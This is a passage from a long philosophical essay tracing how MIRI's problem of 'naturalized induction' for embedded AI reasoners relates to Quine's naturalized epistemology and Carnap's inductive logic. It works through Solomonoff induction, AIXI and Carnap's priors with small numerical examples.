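# Naturalized induction for AI agents and its debt to Quine's naturalized epistemology

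## What the two projects set out to do

Naturalized induction is an open problem in the theory of artificial intelligence. The task is to specify how a reasoning machine can learn from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is learning about. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI, named the problem in the winter of 2013–14. The name resembles the title of "Epistemology Naturalized", a 1969 essay in which the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) proposed that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, become part of the scientific study of human beings. Both projects treat the knower as part of nature. It is less clear what else they have in common, since Quine wanted to study human beings, while MIRI wanted to specify a reasoner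 that no one has built.

### Quine's proposal

The epistemology Quine wanted to replace tried to ground natural science in sense experience, by defining talk of physical bodies in terms of sensations and justifying beliefs about bodies by deriving them from sensations. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, concluded that neither aim could be achieved. Even a generalization as modest as "all ravens are black" can't be derived from sensations, because it covers more ravens than anyone has seen. The definitions fail because a single statement about bodies usually has no sensory consequences of its own. "There is a planet beyond Uranus" implies nothing about what an astronomer will see without a good deal of optics and mechanics. Rudolf Carnap came closest to completing the definitions in 1928, but even his did not translate statements about bodies into statements about sensations. Since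 the stimulation of sensory receptors is all the evidence anyone has ever had, Quine asked why philosophers should not simply study how people get from that stimulation to a picture of the world.

Quine's replacement is set up like an experiment. A physical human being receives input that an experimenter could control, such as light of various frequencies striking the eyes, and over years produces a description of a three-dimensional external world and its history. Quine called the input "meager" and the output "torrential", and he wanted epistemologists to study the relation between them. Vision is a small example of this gap, since light falls on the retina in two dimensions but people see in three without any conscious inference.

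The motive for such a study is still the traditional one of learning how evidence bears on theory and how far theory goes beyond the evidence, but an epistemologist may now use psychology, optics or any other science. Earlier philosophers would have called that circular. Quine agreed that it would be circular if the aim were to validate science from a standpoint prior to it, but he had given up on any such "first philosophy". He saw no harm in the circle for someone who only wants to understand how science arises.

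The investigator is also in the same position as the subject, since everything a psychologist knows about retinas and light came through the psychologist's own retinas. Quine called this "reciprocal containment". Epistemology is part of natural science, as a chapter of psychology, while natural science, including psychology, is something people have projected from the kind of stimulations under study. In a later book he posed the problem as a challenge that arises within science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes as "if our science were true, how could we know it?" The doubt relies on science as much as the answer does, because it is a scientific finding that information about the world reaches people only through impacts on their receptors.

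A full answer would be an empirical account of what people do, open to correction like any other. An engineer would need more than this account to know how to build a reasoner.

### The problem MIRI posed

The standard statement of naturalized induction is on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site where MIRI's researchers published much of their informal work. The problem is to find an algorithm that generalizes and predicts accurately from data, and that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as "reducible to its physical posits". A posit is anything the reasoner's theory holds to exist, such as a particle. In a robot with a camera, the program is electrical activity in a chip, the data are charges in a light sensor and then in memory, and the hypotheses are also charges in memory. If the robot's theory is that everything consists of particles, the theory has to cover these too,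 and the robot should be able to work out that a hammer blow to its memory would change its beliefs.

Rob Bensinger described the problem in a series of posts. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) writes that the leading models of induction do not let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world. The work was part of research on "Friendly AI", the term MIRI then used for highly capable AI that is reliably good for people. The motive was practical, since a machine that cannot represent its own hardware cannot judge what it would gain or lose by altering that hardware.

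Before data arrive, any formal method of induction needs a hypothesis space, which is the set of possibilities to which the reasoner can give nonzero probability, and a prior, which is the probabilities it gives them at the outset. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) has an example small enough to work by hand. A machine named Alice exchanges single bits with a machine named Everett, which stands for everything outside Alice. Alice's hypothesis space has four members: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, sends back the bit it received, or sends the opposite bit. The prior for each is 1/4. Alice sends 1 and receives 1, which refutes "always 0" and "opposite". Bayes' rule then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, raising each of the other two hypotheses to 1/2.

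But suppose Everett alternates between 1 and 0. Alice sends 1 again and receives 0. This also refutes "always 1" and "sends back the same bit", which leaves no hypotheses for Bayes' rule to rescale. Alternation was never in the hypothesis space, so no amount of data could have raised its probability.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The obvious cure for a hypothesis space that is too small is a very large one. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff took as his hypotheses all the programs that a universal computer can run, a universal computer being one that can imitate any other. A program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits receives the weight 2^−ℓ(*p*). Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple explanations, in the sense of short programs, start ahead. Programs that fail to reproduce the data drop out, and the survivors vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights. For a string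 of data *x* and a universal computer *U*, the total surviving weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the predicted probability that the next bit is *b* is M(*xb*)/M(*x*). The total stays at or below 1 provided that no program in the sum is the opening stretch of another.

Two programs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the data are 01010101. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. Program B is 13 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. (These lengths are invented; real ones depend on the choice of computer.) Both programs reproduce the data, so A gets a weight of 2^−10 = 1/1024 and B gets 2^−13 = 1/8192. A's weight is eight times B's, so if these were the only programs that fit the data, their probabilities would be 8/9 and 1/9. A predicts that the next bit is 0 and B predicts 1, so the probability of a 0 is about 0.89. If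 the next bit is 1, A is ruled out and B's probability rises to 1, regardless of their earlier weights.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. It is therefore an ideal, and the LessWrong statement describes it as the leading candidate for a formal account of correct induction, though physically unrealizable.

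Solomonoff's predictor only predicts. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, also acts. At each step the agent sends out an action *a* and receives a percept, which consists of an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The hypotheses are now programs *q* that take in actions and return percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for the action at step *k*, when the last step is *m*, as

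$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting again, the combined weight of every program that would return this history of percepts in response to these actions. It multiplies the total future reward in the square brackets. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the final step to the present, averaging over the possible percepts and choosing the best action at each step.

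Suppose AIXI has one step left and two candidate worlds. The 10-bit world gives a reward of 1 for "left" and nothing for "right", while the 13-bit world gives nothing for "left" and 10 for "right". Going left scores 1 × 1/1024, and going right scores 10 × 1/8192, or 1.25/1024. AIXI therefore goes right, even though the world that rewards this is only one-eighth as probable as the other.

### Cartesian and embedded agents

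In this formula, AIXI, which does the maximizing, is not part of any world. The programs *q* represent everything else, taking AIXI's actions as input and returning percepts. Bensinger calls such models Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other. In Bensinger's usage, a procedure is Cartesian if it treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe, able to perceive physical processes and perhaps change them, but not identical with any of them.

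Alice is a Cartesian agent in this sense. Everett can affect Alice only by sending a bit, and cannot rewrite Alice's program, erase the memory or stop the computation. The surroundings of a real machine can do all of that, and Bensinger's examples are a volcano and a falling anvil. An anvil would end the agent's percepts, and a hypothesis space made up entirely of rules for sending bits contains no hypothesis that corresponds to this. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, raised a related problem about the agent's origin in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Something made the agent, and the world had a history before that, but a hypothesis phrased wholly in terms of what the agent observes cannot represent either fact. AIXI has the further problem that all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them could contain AIXI.

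In a comment on Bensinger's 2014 post, a reader called V_V questioned how much the distinction mattered. V_V argued that a capable learner could come to include itself in its model of the world, and could treat its own destruction as a state in which it can get no further reward. V_V added that humans start out as intuitive dualists and later learn that dualism is wrong. Bensinger conceded that if a crude patch made the flaw harmless, nobody would need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted that patches would suffice, because a machine has to know much more about the physical conditions of its own computations than when they will end. The objection doesn't undermine the definition of a Cartesian agent, but it remains unclear how much a Cartesian starting point would hinder an agent in practice.

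Demski and Garrabrant, both of MIRI, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and the alternative "embedded". Their example of a dualistic agent is Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and their example of an embedded agent is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They say an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment.

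Alexei can hold every game he might be playing in memory and cross off the ones that do not fit, as Alice did with four hypotheses and AIXI does with all programs. Emmy's size alone rules this out, because she cannot store even one complete and exact hypothesis about a world that contains her. The traits also interact. For example, a large enough world may contain copies of the agent, and then it is no longer obvious where the agent's output channel is, because the same decision comes out in more than one place.

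Embedded agency is the wider topic, and includes how an embedded agent should make decisions, how it can build a more intelligent successor that it has reason to trust, and how it can keep its own subsystems from working against it. Naturalized induction is about what the agent should believe, and falls mostly under what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded world-models.

### Where the name came from

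Kosoy told Filan that, as far as she knew, MIRI invented the name "naturalized induction", and the early documents fit her recollection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, first wrote about the problem on Facebook, and Bensinger worked his thoughts into posts. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, dates the first post to 23 December 2013. In it Bensinger traced the problem to algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that produce it, and to formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. Two months later, in *Bridge Collapse*, he introduced the term ("I'm calling naturalized induction") and contrasted it with "Cartesian". By 2021 the term was established enough for Kosoy and Appel to describe their work as a formal theory of naturalized induction in the subtitle of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

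The two posts that launched the term "naturalized induction" do not mention Quine in their text or notes. The reference list of *Bridge Collapse* has twelve entries, none of them by Quine. It includes Descartes' *Meditations* and David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, and most of the other entries concern computation or AI. Readers of the first post argued about "quining", a programmers' word for having a program reproduce its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word in honour of Quine, for his work on self-reference rather than his epistemology.

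Yet people in this circle knew the 1969 essay. More than two years before the first post, Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, told LessWrong's readers that their philosophy was half a century old. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, quoted Quine's lines about settling for psychology and set them beside Yudkowsky's view that a mind can only examine its own trustworthiness by using itself. His post gives mixed evidence on whether LessWrong's philosophy came from Quine. He wrote that it "has its roots in Quinean naturalism", but a few paragraphs later he marvelled at how much the site had got right "without much interaction with" that tradition.

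Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had invented his positions as his work on AI required them and only afterwards looked up the closest philosophical equivalent. He said LessWrong was not a branch of mainstream philosophy. Muehlhauser accepted this account but maintained that the two bodies of thought shared basic assumptions, including naturalized epistemology. Another commenter thought LessWrong instead resembled Carnap's logical empiricism "with a computational twist".

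Yudkowsky's testimony deserves weight because the problem began with him, but it covers less than it may seem to. The positions he named were about the nature of morality, and he was writing before the term "naturalized induction" appeared in either of Bensinger's posts. Another reader in the same discussion observed that abstract ideas pass into general culture and shape the thinking of people who never learn where they came from. Yudkowsky could have been influenced in this way and still honestly denied it. There was also a more direct channel, since Muehlhauser took part in the Facebook discussion of naturalized induction. A commenter copied part of that discussion into the thread under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. In that extract, Muehlhauser asks Yudkowsky to restate the problem in the notation of a rival proposal, and neither mentions Quine. Another reader lamented that the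 original Facebook posts were gone.

At least one participant had read and quoted Quine's essay, but nothing in these documents shows that anyone took the problem, or the word "naturalized", from him. The name may well be a deliberate echo of Quine, but it may equally have come from philosophers' general habit, since 1969, of calling a subject "naturalized" once they have made it part of science.

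### What inheritance could mean

A debt to Quine could be historical influence, shared doctrine or shared method, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Historical influence depends on who read what and whether they would otherwise have written something different. Letters, citations and recollections can be evidence of such influence, but a resemblance between two texts is weak evidence at best.

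Two thinkers can share a doctrine even if neither has read the other. Newton and Leibniz each arrived at the calculus, and their versions overlap whatever either man owed the other. Quine and MIRI's researchers share a doctrine if they hold the same claim to be true, for instance that a knower is a physical object in the world it knows about, and mean the same thing by it.

Sharing a method means working in the same way. Two people can agree that knowers are physical objects but use different methods. One might record how children learn to talk about bodies, while the other proves theorems about programs that no computer could run. Someone can also adopt a philosopher's method but reject the conclusions he reached with it.

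## The case for continuity: no reasoner stands outside nature

There is better evidence that naturalized induction shares a doctrine with Quine than that it came from him. Quine held that nobody can examine human knowledge from outside the world that science describes. Bensinger wanted machines that would not treat themselves as outside the world they describe. On the most favourable reading, Bensinger applied the same doctrine to software that Quine applied to philosophers.

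### Why Quine rejected first philosophy

In his 1969 essay, Quine argued that since empiricists from Hume to Carnap had failed to ground science in sensation, philosophers might as well study how people really get from sensation to science. Sander Verhaegh thinks, in *Quine's Argument from Despair*, that this argument is too weak for Quine's purposes. Someone who agrees that certainty is out of reach can still seek something less than certainty. Jaegwon Kim suggested that basic beliefs need only some initial credibility, and Harvey Siegel described a "moderate first philosophy" that gives up certainty but keeps epistemology independent of science. The failures of Hume and Carnap don't rule out either proposal.

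Verhaegh finds a stronger argument in what Quine wrote before and after the essay. In those writings, the first philosopher's mistake is to suppose that there is a starting point independent of science, whether or not it leads to certainty. The usual candidate was sense data, such as patches of colour, which people supposedly know directly before they know anything about bodies. Carlson's *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* builds on Verhaegh's work to explain why Quine thought this was hopeless. Sense data are themselves posits, and rather obscure ones. People describe private sensations by referring to public things, as when they call a colour orange or compare a smell to rotten eggs. Even a perfect derivation of physics from sense data would therefore base clearer beliefs on less clear ones. This argument also applies to the moderates if their basic beliefs are supposed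 to be independent of science.

A determined first philosopher can still resist this argument, because sense data look like shaky posits in light of our present theory of the world, and the first philosopher is questioning that theory. Barry Stroud objected along these lines that empirical science cannot answer the traditional philosopher's question. Quine held that anyone who asks that question has to ask it from within our present theory.

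Quine's picture of how people improve a theory without standing outside it comes from Otto Neurath, who belonged with Carnap to the Vienna Circle of philosophers. Neurath compared inquirers to a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it. The sailor can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and he has no dry dock in which to take the whole hull apart. Quine applied the comparison to philosophers as well as scientists. In passages that Chen (2025) collects in *Quine's naturalism*, Quine denies that there is any "external vantage point" and describes a philosopher who provisionally believes the inherited theory of the world, expects parts of it to be wrong and tries to improve it from within. These revisions can be drastic, since Quine thought that experience might in principle lead people to give up any statement, even one of logic.

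The boat also makes sense of reciprocal containment, in which science and epistemology each contain the other. Quine said that they do so in different senses. Science contains epistemology, the study of knowers, as one subject among others, while epistemology contains science as the thing to be explained, since science is a product of knowers. Similarly, a grammar of English written in English is part of the language it describes.

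### Alice and Everett

Bensinger's Alice and Everett are Turing machines, the abstract computers that theorists use to define what is computable. Each has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for calculations. Each bit that one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape, and nothing else passes between them. Hutter calls this the cybernetic agent model, and AIXI is built on it.

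Suppose someone invents a pill that edits Alice's memory. For Alice, a hypothesis is a rule that fixes which bit Everett will send after any given exchange, so two hypotheses can differ only in the bits they predict. The pill instead changes what is on her work tape, which in the model only her own program can do. Everett may edit the tape or leave it alone and send exactly the same bits either way, in which case Alice has a single hypothesis for both worlds. Because no hypothesis represents the pill, Alice can't assign it a probability, and no evidence can make it seem likelier.

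The four hypotheses from Bensinger's example (always 0, always 1, same bit, opposite bit) show how altering Alice's record can eliminate a correct hypothesis, though the following calculation is not his. Suppose Everett's rule is to send back the same bit. Alice sends 1, receives 1 and records this on the work tape, which leaves "always 1" and "same bit". Before the next round, Everett changes the record to "sent 0, received 1". Going by this record, Alice keeps "always 1" and "opposite bit" instead. Alice then sends 0 and receives 0, which refutes both. No hypotheses are left, although "same bit" predicted every bit correctly.

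These hypotheses also cannot represent a volcano that melts the machine, since every one of them supplies a next bit. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem. A bigger hypothesis space of the same kind would not help, because AIXI's already contains every computable rule for returning percepts, and those rules do nothing else. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger concluded that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant see dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

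The blind spot is narrower than these examples may suggest, because a Cartesian reasoner can treat some of its own hardware as part of the environment. If crossed wires make a robot's left arm move whenever its program selects the right, the reasoner can learn that the environment swaps left and right. It can handle a faulty camera in the same way. But it cannot treat its own choosing as part of the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's actions adapt to its percepts, but the model assumes that its policy, the rule that turns percepts into actions, is fixed and that nothing in the environment can change it. That assumption fails if the agent takes a pill that rewrites the policy.

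Bensinger considered two repairs. The smaller one lets Everett respond to Alice's bit in any way, including by corrupting the work tape or destroying Alice. That would be enough to account for pills and volcanoes. He preferred the larger repair, which puts Alice inside Everett as a subsystem that obeys the same laws as everything around it. He argued that the line between an agent and its environment is useful but blurry and changeable, so a machine shouldn't have it built in as a fact about the universe.

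Bensinger also expected a machine with a physical model of itself to cope better with dangers that its programmers had not foreseen. Another of his imaginary machines, Cai, has the goal of turning tiles grey. If Cai learns that its actions depend on its beliefs, and its beliefs on a sensor on its left side, it can work out that a broken sensor would mean fewer grey tiles. Its programmers would not have to list the sensor as something to protect, as they would for a Cartesian machine. Bensinger admitted that all this was informal and that nobody had yet worked out how to write such a program.

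Bensinger still wanted to keep some distinctions between minds and other things. His cautionary example was TALE-SPIN, a 1970s story-writing program that handled falling as if gravity were a character who carried people about. In one of its stories, an ant falls into a river and is rescued by a friendly bird, but gravity drowns because it has no friends to rescue it. Bensinger's naturalized machine would still treat data and hypotheses as different types, and it would have revisable beliefs about which parts of its hardware they correspond to.

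The closest resemblance between the two projects is that a machine doing naturalized induction would be in a position very like Quine's reciprocal containment. As Bensinger defines the task in *Naturalized Induction*, the machine's theory of the world has to cover its own data and hypotheses. The theory would be stored in the machine as a pattern, and the machine would be one of the objects the theory describes.

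### Two errors called Cartesian

Both men used Descartes' name for the view they opposed, but this is weaker evidence because they meant different things by it. Quine wrote of the "Cartesian quest for certainty", whereas Bensinger meant the separation of the reasoner from the physical world. The label was also used in AI research before Bensinger's posts. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the phrase "Cartesian dualist", for agents that are separate from their environments, to a 2012 paper by Orseau and Ring.

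Descartes looked for beliefs that were beyond doubt and also concluded that his mind could exist without his body, but a person can do either without the other. A materialist who tried to deduce all of physics from self-evident axioms would be seeking certainty without separating mind from world. Solomonoff induction separates the reasoner from the world without seeking certainty about it. It takes its data as certain and everything beyond them as more or less probable, so Quine's objection to the quest for certainty doesn't apply to such a reasoner.

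If Verhaegh is right, though, Quine's main target was a standpoint independent of science, not certainty, and a Solomonoff reasoner has something close to such a standpoint. It can revise any belief about what causes its percepts, but it cannot conclude that the percepts are charges in a sensor which a loose connection could corrupt. Nothing it learns about the world can count against its rule for learning, either. Quine denied sense data this special status because he considered them posits like the rest, and Bensinger wanted a machine's data to lose it too. The surviving doctrine is that a reasoner's evidence and its way of reasoning are part of the world it is reasoning about, and that what it learns about the world may bear on how far to trust them.

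Even so, Quine and Bensinger used this doctrine for different purposes. Quine argued that a philosopher who wants to justify physics has no beliefs to start from that are independent of our knowledge of the physical world. Bensinger was concerned with representation: a machine whose hypotheses all leave it out will make bad predictions about itself, whether or not it is used to justify physics. Neither point entails the other. Someone could accept that they are an entirely physical organism and still hope for a first philosophy.

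It is also unclear how much of the surviving doctrine is specifically Quine's. Chen, following Verhaegh, distinguishes three kinds of naturalism in Quine's work. Metaphysical naturalism holds that only natural things exist. Methodological naturalism holds that inquiry into nature must rely on the methods of science. Metaphilosophical naturalism, as Verhaegh calls it, denies that philosophers have a special perspective from which to question all of science at once. Naturalized induction needs at least part of metaphysical naturalism, because the machine has to count itself as a natural thing. But materialists believed the same about people long before Quine, and MIRI's researchers could have learned it without him.

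Metaphilosophical naturalism is more distinctively Quine's, and the parallel with it is less secure. The programmers settle the machine's hypothesis space and prior before it has any data, and for the machine those choices look much like a first philosophy. A defender of continuity could answer that the programmers are in Neurath's boat too, since they choose the prior using inherited science and can rebuild the machine if it learns badly. That answer is reasonable, but it attributes the Quinean attitude to the programmers, and the machine may not share it.

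### Who has argued for continuity

The parallel between Quine's rejection of first philosophy and Bensinger's rejection of the Alice–Everett model is a reconstruction that neither man drew himself, and so is the parallel between reciprocal containment and a machine that models its own memory. Verhaegh, Carlson and Chen defend Quine against other epistemologists in a debate about whether he abandoned the traditional questions or found a better way to ask them.

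Muehlhauser came closest to arguing for continuity when he compared Quine with Yudkowsky in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, but his subject was LessWrong's philosophy in general. In the comments he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had articulated naturalized epistemology very well before Quine. He also added a note advising people not to read Quine, because he thought statistics, AI and cognitive science would be far more useful.

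The replies were mixed. One reader thought the image of the boat was confused and wanted to replace it with a Bayesian account in which each new state of belief follows logically from the one before. Yudkowsky granted that calling epistemology a branch of cognitive science might count as an exciting position among philosophers, but complained that it did not tell him how to build an AI.

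## The case against: formal priors belong to Carnap's tradition

Yudkowsky could not learn from Quine how to build an AI, but Rudolf Carnap's work came closer to what he needed. Carnap spent his last decades trying to specify the probabilities from which a perfectly rational reasoner would start. His student Ray Solomonoff turned that project into Solomonoff induction, which Bensinger set out to repair or replace in his posts on naturalized induction. Naturalized induction therefore belongs by descent to the programme that Quine wanted philosophers to give up.

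The descent of formal priors from Carnap's tradition is easy to document, but showing that Quine's objection to Carnap applies to them is harder, because Quine was objecting to an earlier part of Carnap's work.

### Constructing the world from experience

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928), Carnap tried to define the concepts of science in terms of experience. He started from "elementary experiences", which are momentary cross-sections of one person's stream of experience, and a relation of remembered similarity between them. He meant to construct everything else from these using logic and set theory. A colour becomes, roughly, a set of experiences that resemble one another in a certain way, and physical things come much later, as sets built out of such sets. Carnap called this a rational reconstruction. He didn't claim that anyone had acquired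 the concept of a body this way, and any construction that correctly reproduced what we say about bodies would have satisfied him.

Earlier empiricists lacked the tools for this. Hume identified an apple with people's impressions of it, so he had to conclude that calling it the same apple from one look to the next is a confusion. Quine credits Jeremy Bentham with the solution, which is to translate whole sentences instead of single words. Nobody needs to find an average family to explain "the average family has two children", because the whole sentence translates into one about the number of children and the number of families. Carnap could hope to treat sentences about apples similarly.

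In *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, French (2015) recalls that as a student he read the *Aufbau*, "somewhat naively", as an algorithm for constructing the world. Read that way, the book looks like an ancestor of AI research, since it describes how to get from a stream of experience to a physical world.

Carnap did not define the step that assigns colours and other sense qualities to points in physical space and time. He listed conditions that the assignment should satisfy as well as possible, and expected to revise it as experience accumulated. Whether a point counts as red therefore depends on the best overall fit to all the experience, and no fixed sentence about experiences can replace "this point is red". Quine concluded that the *Aufbau* would not have provided a translation even if Carnap had filled in every detail. But finding the best overall fit to the data and revising it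 as more arrive is a fair description of induction, so the book begins to resemble Solomonoff's work at the same step where it fails as a translation.

### Two priors for three balls

From the mid-1940s Carnap worked on how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that it does not entail. For example, if every raven observed so far has had two wings, this supports the hypothesis that the next one will too, but does not entail it. Sterkenburg explains in a doctoral thesis on Solomonoff's theory that Carnap treated such support as partial entailment, measured by probability, and identified this probability with the degree of belief that an ideally rational agent ought to have.

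Carnap's method starts from full descriptions of a possible world, which state for every individual whether it has each property. A function *m* gives each description a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The weight of any other statement is the total weight of the descriptions in which it is true. The degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h* is then

$$c(h,e) = \frac{m(e \wedge h)}{m(e)}$$

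Here *m* is a prior, and the formula updates it just as Bayes' rule updated Alice's.

The results depend heavily on *m*. Suppose the world consists of three balls, each red (R) or not (N), so there are eight full descriptions. One natural choice of *m* gives each description the same weight, 1/8. Another gives each of the four possible numbers of red balls a weight of 1/4, split equally among the descriptions with that number.

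| Red balls | Full descriptions | Weight of each description if all counts are equal | Weight of each description if all descriptions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | RRR | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | RRN, RNR, NRR | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 1 | RNN, NRN, NNR | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 0 | NNN | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Suppose the first two balls are red, so only RRR and RRN remain. With equal counts, their weights are 1/4 and 1/12, which sum to 1/3, so the probability that the third ball is red is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. With equal descriptions, both weights are 1/8, and the probability is 1/2.

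A reasoner with the second prior never learns. In a larger world, it could see a million balls, all red, and still give the next one a probability of 1/2 of being red. Carnap rejected this prior because it contradicts the basic principle of inductive reasoning, that people should learn from experience. A reasoner with the first prior does learn, since after seeing *t* balls, *n* of them red, it gives the next a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2) of being red. This formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession.

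Both priors treat similar cases alike, but they disagree about which cases are similar. Carnap conceded that the possible counts are not really on a par, since some correspond to a single description and others to three. He therefore thought that only its consequences could justify the equal-count prior. In 1952 he made it one member of an infinite family, in which the probability that the next ball is red is

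$$\frac{n + \lambda/2}{t + \lambda}$$

The number λ sets the prior's weight relative to the observed frequency. After two red balls, λ = 2 gives a probability of 3/4 that the next ball is red, and as λ grows, this probability approaches 1/2. Setting λ to 0 gives 1, making the reasoner certain of a third red ball after seeing only two, and Carnap too found such results implausible.

### Carnap's robot

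In a 1962 paper, "The Aim of Inductive Logic", Carnap described an ideal reasoner that could be a robot, with organs for perceiving, remembering, processing data, deciding and acting. He laid down four requirements for its beliefs:

- Its degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability.
- It must not give probability 0 to anything that is possible.
- It must change its beliefs only by updating on evidence.
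- Its initial beliefs must treat individuals alike, so that swapping two balls in a description leaves the probability unchanged.

Alice fails the second requirement, because her prior gave probability 0 to what an alternating Everett would send.

In the passages that French quotes, however, Carnap treats the robot mainly as an aid to thought. He thought that considering its design would help people find rules of rationality, which could then be used both to build robots and to advise people. In a version of the paper published in 1971, he wrote only that it "might" help. He also reported there that infinitely many starting functions still satisfied all the axioms he accepted, and that he did not know whether further axioms would reduce them to one.

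Carnap separated the rationality of a starting function from its success. "Success depends upon the particular contingent circumstances, rationality does not", he wrote. He judged a starting function by asking whether it would lead to unreasonable decisions in conceivable worlds, given conceivable series of observations, and did not consult psychologists about what people do. Bensinger used much the same method when he tested designs for a reasoner against imaginary cases involving pills, volcanoes and anvils.

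The statistician Leonard Savage wrote to Carnap in 1963 that if he were going to build a robot, he would build it "with my own present credence". His robot would begin with everything he had learned about the world, which puts Savage closer than Carnap to Neurath's sailor, who starts from the boat he has. Carnap's robot would begin with no evidence, as do Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the formal models that MIRI's researchers started from.

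### What Solomonoff took from Carnap

In 1946 Solomonoff entered the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught him. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Solomonoff's widow, Grace Solomonoff, ranks Carnap as the most important of his teachers. Carnap's papers include four pages of notes from March 1951 headed "R.J. Solomonoff", with calculations on a prior based on Claude Shannon's measure of information. Sterkenburg found no evidence that Carnap ever read what Solomonoff went on to publish.

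Solomonoff repeatedly acknowledged his debt to Carnap. His 1964 paper sets the problem "in the language of Carnap": given a long string of symbols *T*, find the degree of confirmation *c*(*a*, *T*) that *a* comes next. In his 1997 history of his discovery, which Sterkenburg also quotes, Solomonoff said he liked Carnap's idea of representing the universe as a digital string and going straight from data to probabilities without considering theories. He disliked Carnap's method of calculating the prior because it depended on the language used to describe the universe, and because a richer language made predictions less responsive to the data. He considered his own theory "close to Carnap's model" but free of these difficulties. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, he called his method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap" with a more complex probability function.

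Carnap and Solomonoff also put the same condition on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a conditional probability gives an agent fair betting odds only if the condition contains all the agent's relevant evidence. Solomonoff required the string to contain all the information the reasoner is to use.

Solomonoff kept Carnap's plan of putting a prior on strings and updating it, but based the prior on program length instead of Carnap's symmetries. The string 01010101 from the earlier example shows the difference. Carnap's equal-count prior ignores order and depends only on the counts, four 0s and four 1s, so it gives a probability of 5/10 that the next digit is 0. Its predictions stay close to 1/2 however long the alternation continues. The two-program version of Solomonoff induction gave a probability of about 0.89 that the next digit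 is 0, because a short program prints the alternating pattern.

The replacement came from sources other than Carnap. Solomonoff took the link between information and probability from Shannon, and he learned about Turing machines after his time at Chicago, from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the founders of AI. By Grace Solomonoff's account, he had been looking for a general method of solving problems since he was about sixteen, before he met Carnap. Sterkenburg adds that Solomonoff was too optimistic about escaping Carnap's dependence on language, because someone still has to divide experience into discrete symbols before any program can process it. Solomonoff's portrait of Carnap was also not entirely fair, since Carnap thought that choosing the right language was a crucial part of the work and regarded each of his systems as provisional.

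By the early 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam also read Carnap's inductive logic as a design for a learning machine, but he used this reading to attack it. Any prior that a computer can calculate can be used to generate a sequence of bits. Each new bit is 0 if the prior, given the earlier bits, assigns 1 a probability above 1/2. Otherwise the new bit is 1. A computer could also generate this sequence, yet the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Therefore, no computable prior can learn every computable pattern.

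Solomonoff induction can learn every such pattern, but only because no computer can calculate it. In 1964, Solomonoff described a model that was a weighted sum over all computable ways of assigning probabilities. Because the sum was not itself computable, he observed that "it does not include itself in the summation". AIXI cannot include itself among its hypotheses either, so part of MIRI's problem had already appeared in Carnap's tradition fifty years before the problem was named.

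In one respect, MIRI's problem is even closer to Carnap's version than to Solomonoff's. Carnap's string was supposed to describe a whole universe, including, according to Grace Solomonoff, the description itself. Ray Solomonoff applied the method only to the data a reasoner has, and AIXI inherited that restriction. A prior over worlds that contain the reasoner would partly return to Carnap's idea, although he did not explain how a reasoner could locate itself in such a description.

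### Whether Quine's objection applies to a prior

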